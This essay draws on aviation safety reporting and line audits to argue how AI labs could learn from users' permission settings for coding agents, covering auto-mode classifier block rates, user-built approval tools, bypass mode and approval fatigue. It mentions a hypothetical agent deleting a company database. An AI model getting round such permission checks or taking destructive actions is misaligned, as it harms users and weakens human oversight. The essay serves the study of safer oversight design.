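On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

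Anyone can file a report. NASA received 8,846 in February 2026. Pilots of airliners and air taxis sent 53% of them, flight attendants 15% and mechanics 3%. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter for details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt and destroys the original report.

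NASA runs the system because the FAA, which pays for it, can also punish pilots. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) bars the agency from using a report against anyone unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA will also waive any fine or suspension for a violation it learns of in some other way, if the person reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.

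The waiver is therefore available to a pilot who strays below an assigned altitude by mistake, but not to one who descends on purpose to get under a cloud. The FAA still can't use the second pilot's report against them, but without the waiver, someone who uses a deliberate workaround has less to gain from filing one. The ten-day limit probably also favours events that radar or a colleague may have noticed over habits that nobody is watching. Crews won't report a practice that has come to seem normal to them.

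NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts led to small repairs. Los Angeles airport, for example, agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could misread in bad weather. NASA says the reports also helped lead to TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, and to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks at critical stages of a flight. But NASA cannot order repairs, and it calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The number of reports doesn't help to estimate it, because a rise can mean more danger or more willingness to report.

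### Warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. NTSB chair Homendy (2026) compares pilots' earlier reports with radar data in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Pilots had filed about 18 reports a year, through one voluntary scheme, of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. Tracking data showed helicopters on two routes passing within 500 feet of an airliner 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. Even if each report described a different one of these passes, pilots would have reported only about a quarter of them to that scheme.

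More reports might not have prevented the collision. An automated FAA system had flagged 874 possible dangers around the airport in three years, and reviewers classed none of them as a near collision. They mostly checked whether someone had broken a rule, so they missed the risk that built up while people followed the rules. A lab that reviewed agents' sessions one at a time for policy violations could make the same mistake.

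Controllers in the tower had seen the danger and, after a near miss in the same area in 2013, proposed moving or closing the helicopter route. They later proposed marking "hotspots" on pilots' charts, but the FAA rejected the markings because its rules reserved that term for traffic on the ground. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* adds that, according to the board's staff, controllers feared retaliation and managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility look bad.

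In October 2026 the FAA exempted some voluntary safety information from public-records requests. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, explains that the order covers information shared through a government-industry partnership, and excludes reckless conduct and intentional falsification. More organisations may share what they know if it stays secret, but secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when the FAA ignores a warning. The NTSB has recommended a public database of close encounters, which would help because radar data can show where aircraft pass too close without exposing anyone who filed a report.

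### Observers on normal flights

In a line operations safety audit, trained observers sit in the cockpit on scheduled flights and record the difficulties the crew meets, the mistakes it makes and how it handles both, so the audit doesn't depend on anyone reporting a problem. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), who helped develop the method, trace it in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* to 1994, when Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots were using what they had learned in training. By 2018, the organisation that runs most of these audits had worked with more than 80 operators and collected 25,000 observations (AIN, 2018).

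The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) recommends that most observers be the airline's own pilots, with 10 to 20% from outside because staff stop noticing their own airline's oddities. Observers record no names, flight numbers or dates. Crews can refuse to be observed, and managers and the pilots' union jointly promise that nobody will use the data to discipline pilots. The FAA warns that if pilots didn't trust these protections, they would put on an "angel" performance for the observer. Klinect and colleagues knew of no pilot disciplined over anything seen in more than 2,200 audited flights, though an airline might not have told them.

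One stated purpose of an audit is to understand pilots' "shortcuts and workarounds." The FAA suggests that if 5% of crews get a spoken callout wrong, the problem may be with those crews, but if 50% do, it is probably with the procedure. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* urges the industry to study successful everyday work and act before harm appears in the usual safety indicators.

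The best-known result comes from Continental Airlines, which trained all its pilots in managing errors after an audit in 1996. A second audit in 2000 found 70% fewer approaches that failed the airline's criteria for a stable descent. The manager of the training reported this figure, and there was no comparison with an airline that had changed nothing. Pilots may also have known better by 2000 what the audit observers were looking for. Flight recorder data could have shown whether this affected the result, since it also covers flights with no observer on board.

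Audits take a lot of time, and they miss rare behaviour. Observers can spend three or four hours writing up one flight, and the FAA suggests observing at least 50 flights for each type of aircraft. If crews use a workaround on one flight in 100, an audit of 50 flights has a 61% chance of missing it.

### Fixes that users build first

The economist Eric von Hippel has studied what he calls **lead users**, people who need something before most of the market does and build it themselves. *Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) explains why their solutions often come before commercial products. At first only a few people have the need, so a manufacturer sees little to gain from meeting it. The manufacturer would also have to find out exactly what these users want, which they already know.

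Manufacturers can overlook these solutions even when they ask customers what they want. If a customer mentions building a device to make a task easier, market researchers tend to record the wish for convenience and leave out the device. Some companies have better ways of finding users' solutions. The statistics company StataCorp watches websites where users post tests they have written, then develops its own versions of the most useful ones. Technicon, which made medical equipment, held seminars where users described their modifications to each other while its engineers listened.

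Von Hippel and colleagues compared five product ideas at the manufacturer 3M that came from studying lead users with 42 that came from its usual methods. Forecast annual sales averaged $146 million for the lead-user ideas and $18 million for the others. But these were forecasts for a small number of ideas that 3M had already chosen to fund, and they measure commercial promise, not safety.

Lead users may be a less reliable guide to safety. They build what solves their own problems, so they could be much better than the lab at finding ways to save time but no better than anyone else at protecting other people.

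Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, did some of both. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer story published by Anthropic, describes a tool that Zhou began building before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine actions, about 90% of the total, and the tool sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack. Nuro's engineers hated answering permission prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip the checks. That restriction probably explains why Zhou built a better check instead of turning the prompts off.

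Zhou shelved the tool when Anthropic released auto mode. The first stage of auto mode's classifier flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, close to the share that Zhou's tool treated as sensitive. A second stage then decides which of those to block, leaving 0.4% blocked, whereas Zhou's tool asked a colleague. At 200 actions a day, Zhou's tool would ask about 20 questions, while auto mode would block roughly one action. Nobody has published a test of Zhou's tool, so it's unclear whether Nuro lost any protection by switching. There is also no sign that Anthropic knew about the tool, so although Zhou saw the need early, this isn't an example of a lab learning from a user.

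The limits that customers still add to auto mode may be more useful to Anthropic. Zhou leaves auto mode when Claude Code reviews a colleague's code, so that he can check each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health set auto mode never to approve messages to other people. Both engineers, who work at different companies, decided that an agent shouldn't communicate with others on their behalf unchecked. Their agreement is only weak evidence because Anthropic chose them for a promotional article, but a lab could easily count how many other users have made the same change.

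### Do users' additions reduce harm?

Many users add their own checks. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 39.1% of practitioners said they use another tool or agent to check an agent's work, and 73.9% said they review its changes themselves.

Developers also write restrictions into project files that the agent reads before it starts work. Salerno and colleagues describe a preliminary study by Treude and colleagues, which found developers using such files to set requirements for privacy, fairness and accountability. Gao and colleagues studied "skills", which are reusable sets of instructions for agents. They found that developers commonly copied skills from each other and adapted the working steps, but left the limits on the agent's behaviour largely unchanged. Copying can spread a good safeguard quickly, but it can also carry a rule into a project it doesn't fit. Restrictions in these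 files are also weaker than a deny rule, because the model can misread or ignore them.

No published study appears to have measured whether additions like these reduce harm in ordinary work. The closest evidence is Yan's experiment, in which people who wrote their own rules for an unfamiliar assistant blocked fewer excess actions than people who reviewed every action. Rules that a team has refined for months might work better, but the experiment is a good reason not to assume so.

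A lab could find out by offering a popular restriction to a randomly chosen half of its users and counting accidents in both halves. If one session in 10,000 ends in a serious accidental deletion and the restriction prevents half of these, a standard calculation shows that each group would need about 470,000 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large lab could run a test of that size, unlike a customer such as Nuro.

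### Usage data, privacy and consent

A lab can learn a lot by counting users' settings. Nearly half of Claude Code's active users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. By the FAA's rule of thumb, that suggests a problem with the permission prompts more than with the users. Ask and deny rules are just as informative because they show where users want more protection than the default provides.

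Approvals are harder to interpret. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Researchers are building systems that learn from a developer's past decisions when to ask for approval. If the developer was approving by reflex, such a system could learn to stop asking about actions the developer would have refused after reading the prompt. Refusals are also ambiguous, since the developer may be rejecting one command or the agent's whole approach.

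The data may show no trace of some extensions, such as the nurses' preparation for their Sepsis Watch calls or a backup that a programmer makes before starting an agent.

A lab usually needs to see the surrounding code and files to judge whether an approved command was dangerous. These may belong to the programmer's employer or contain information about its customers, and the programmer can't consent for either. Anonymising the data is also harder than for NASA, because code can reveal which company it came from even after all the names are removed. Software on the user's computer could count actions and send the lab only the totals. That would protect privacy much better, but the lab wouldn't learn why people acted as they did.

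Relying on consent can also distort the results. If a quarter of users work in bypass mode, and 20% of them agree to share their data compared with 40% of everyone else, bypass users would make up only 14% of the sample. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions covered only accounts that had agreed to share data, so it could be similarly biased in either direction.

Users may also behave differently if their employer can see the same data. Employers have good reasons to want monitoring. Magnussen says it gives Garner Health much more confidence in letting employees build their own workflows. But employees who expect to get in trouble over a setting may switch to a personal account. Aviation handles this conflict by sending the reports to NASA, not the FAA. An independent body could do the same for AI agents, as long as labs had to respond to its findings.

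### What incident laws leave out

Two American state laws require AI developers to report incidents, but only severe ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law gives large developers 72 hours to report and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

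An agent's deletion of a company's database would probably not meet California's definition of a reportable incident if nobody was hurt, and a widespread habit of approving everything certainly wouldn't. The laws are closer to the duty to report an aircraft accident than to NASA's confidential reporting system, which aviation keeps separate. SB 53 protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but neither law gives a programmer a confidential way to report that their team has stopped reading approval prompts.

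Extending these laws to everyday practice could backfire. If a lab had to report every near miss within 72 hours or face a fine, it would have a reason not to look for them. Mandatory reporting suits events too serious for a developer to keep to itself, but a voluntary system that protects those who report is more likely to reveal everyday habits.

### When a common habit is dangerous

The main objection to learning from users is that a lab may make a dangerous habit official. If a practice causes serious damage in one session in 100,000, a lab that studies 10,000 sessions has a 90% chance of seeing no damage. If the lab then makes the practice the default for a million sessions a day, the practice will cause serious damage about ten times a day.

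The FAA's rule of thumb doesn't solve this problem. An audit of earlier start-ups at Bayer would have found operators bypassing the interlock repeatedly without an explosion. How often people depart from a procedure is evidence about the obstacle they face, but it is little help in judging the danger.

The FAA warns of "false expertise", a shortcut based on a mistaken belief about safety, and expects audits to find it. But an observer can recognise false expertise only by knowing what the control protects against. Watching Bayer's operators, for example, would not have revealed that the pressure relief system depended on the interlock.

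A habit can also become more dangerous as it spreads. Experienced Claude Code users favour automatic approval, but they also habitually interrupt the agent. If a lab copied only the automatic approval, beginners would get the same freedom without the habit of interrupting.

The objection is therefore a strong reason not to copy workarounds, but a lab can still learn from them by removing the obstacle that caused them. AHRQ's *Hospital processes are the usual causes for workarounds to medication barcode scanning* reports that Koppel and colleagues gave hospitals similar advice: make following the policy easier than departing from it. Anthropic did something like this when it replaced most prompts with a classifier instead of making bypass mode the default. A lab can also test a new default before release by planting dangerous actions, though this covers only the dangers its staff have thought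 of.

Copying an extension is usually safer than copying a bypass, because an unnecessary check mostly wastes time. But if a lab turned every popular ask rule into a default, users would soon face as many prompts as before and stop reading them. The best candidates for defaults are rules for actions that nobody can undo. A user can't take back a message once a colleague has read it, so a prompt before sending it is more useful than a prompt before an edit that version control can reverse.
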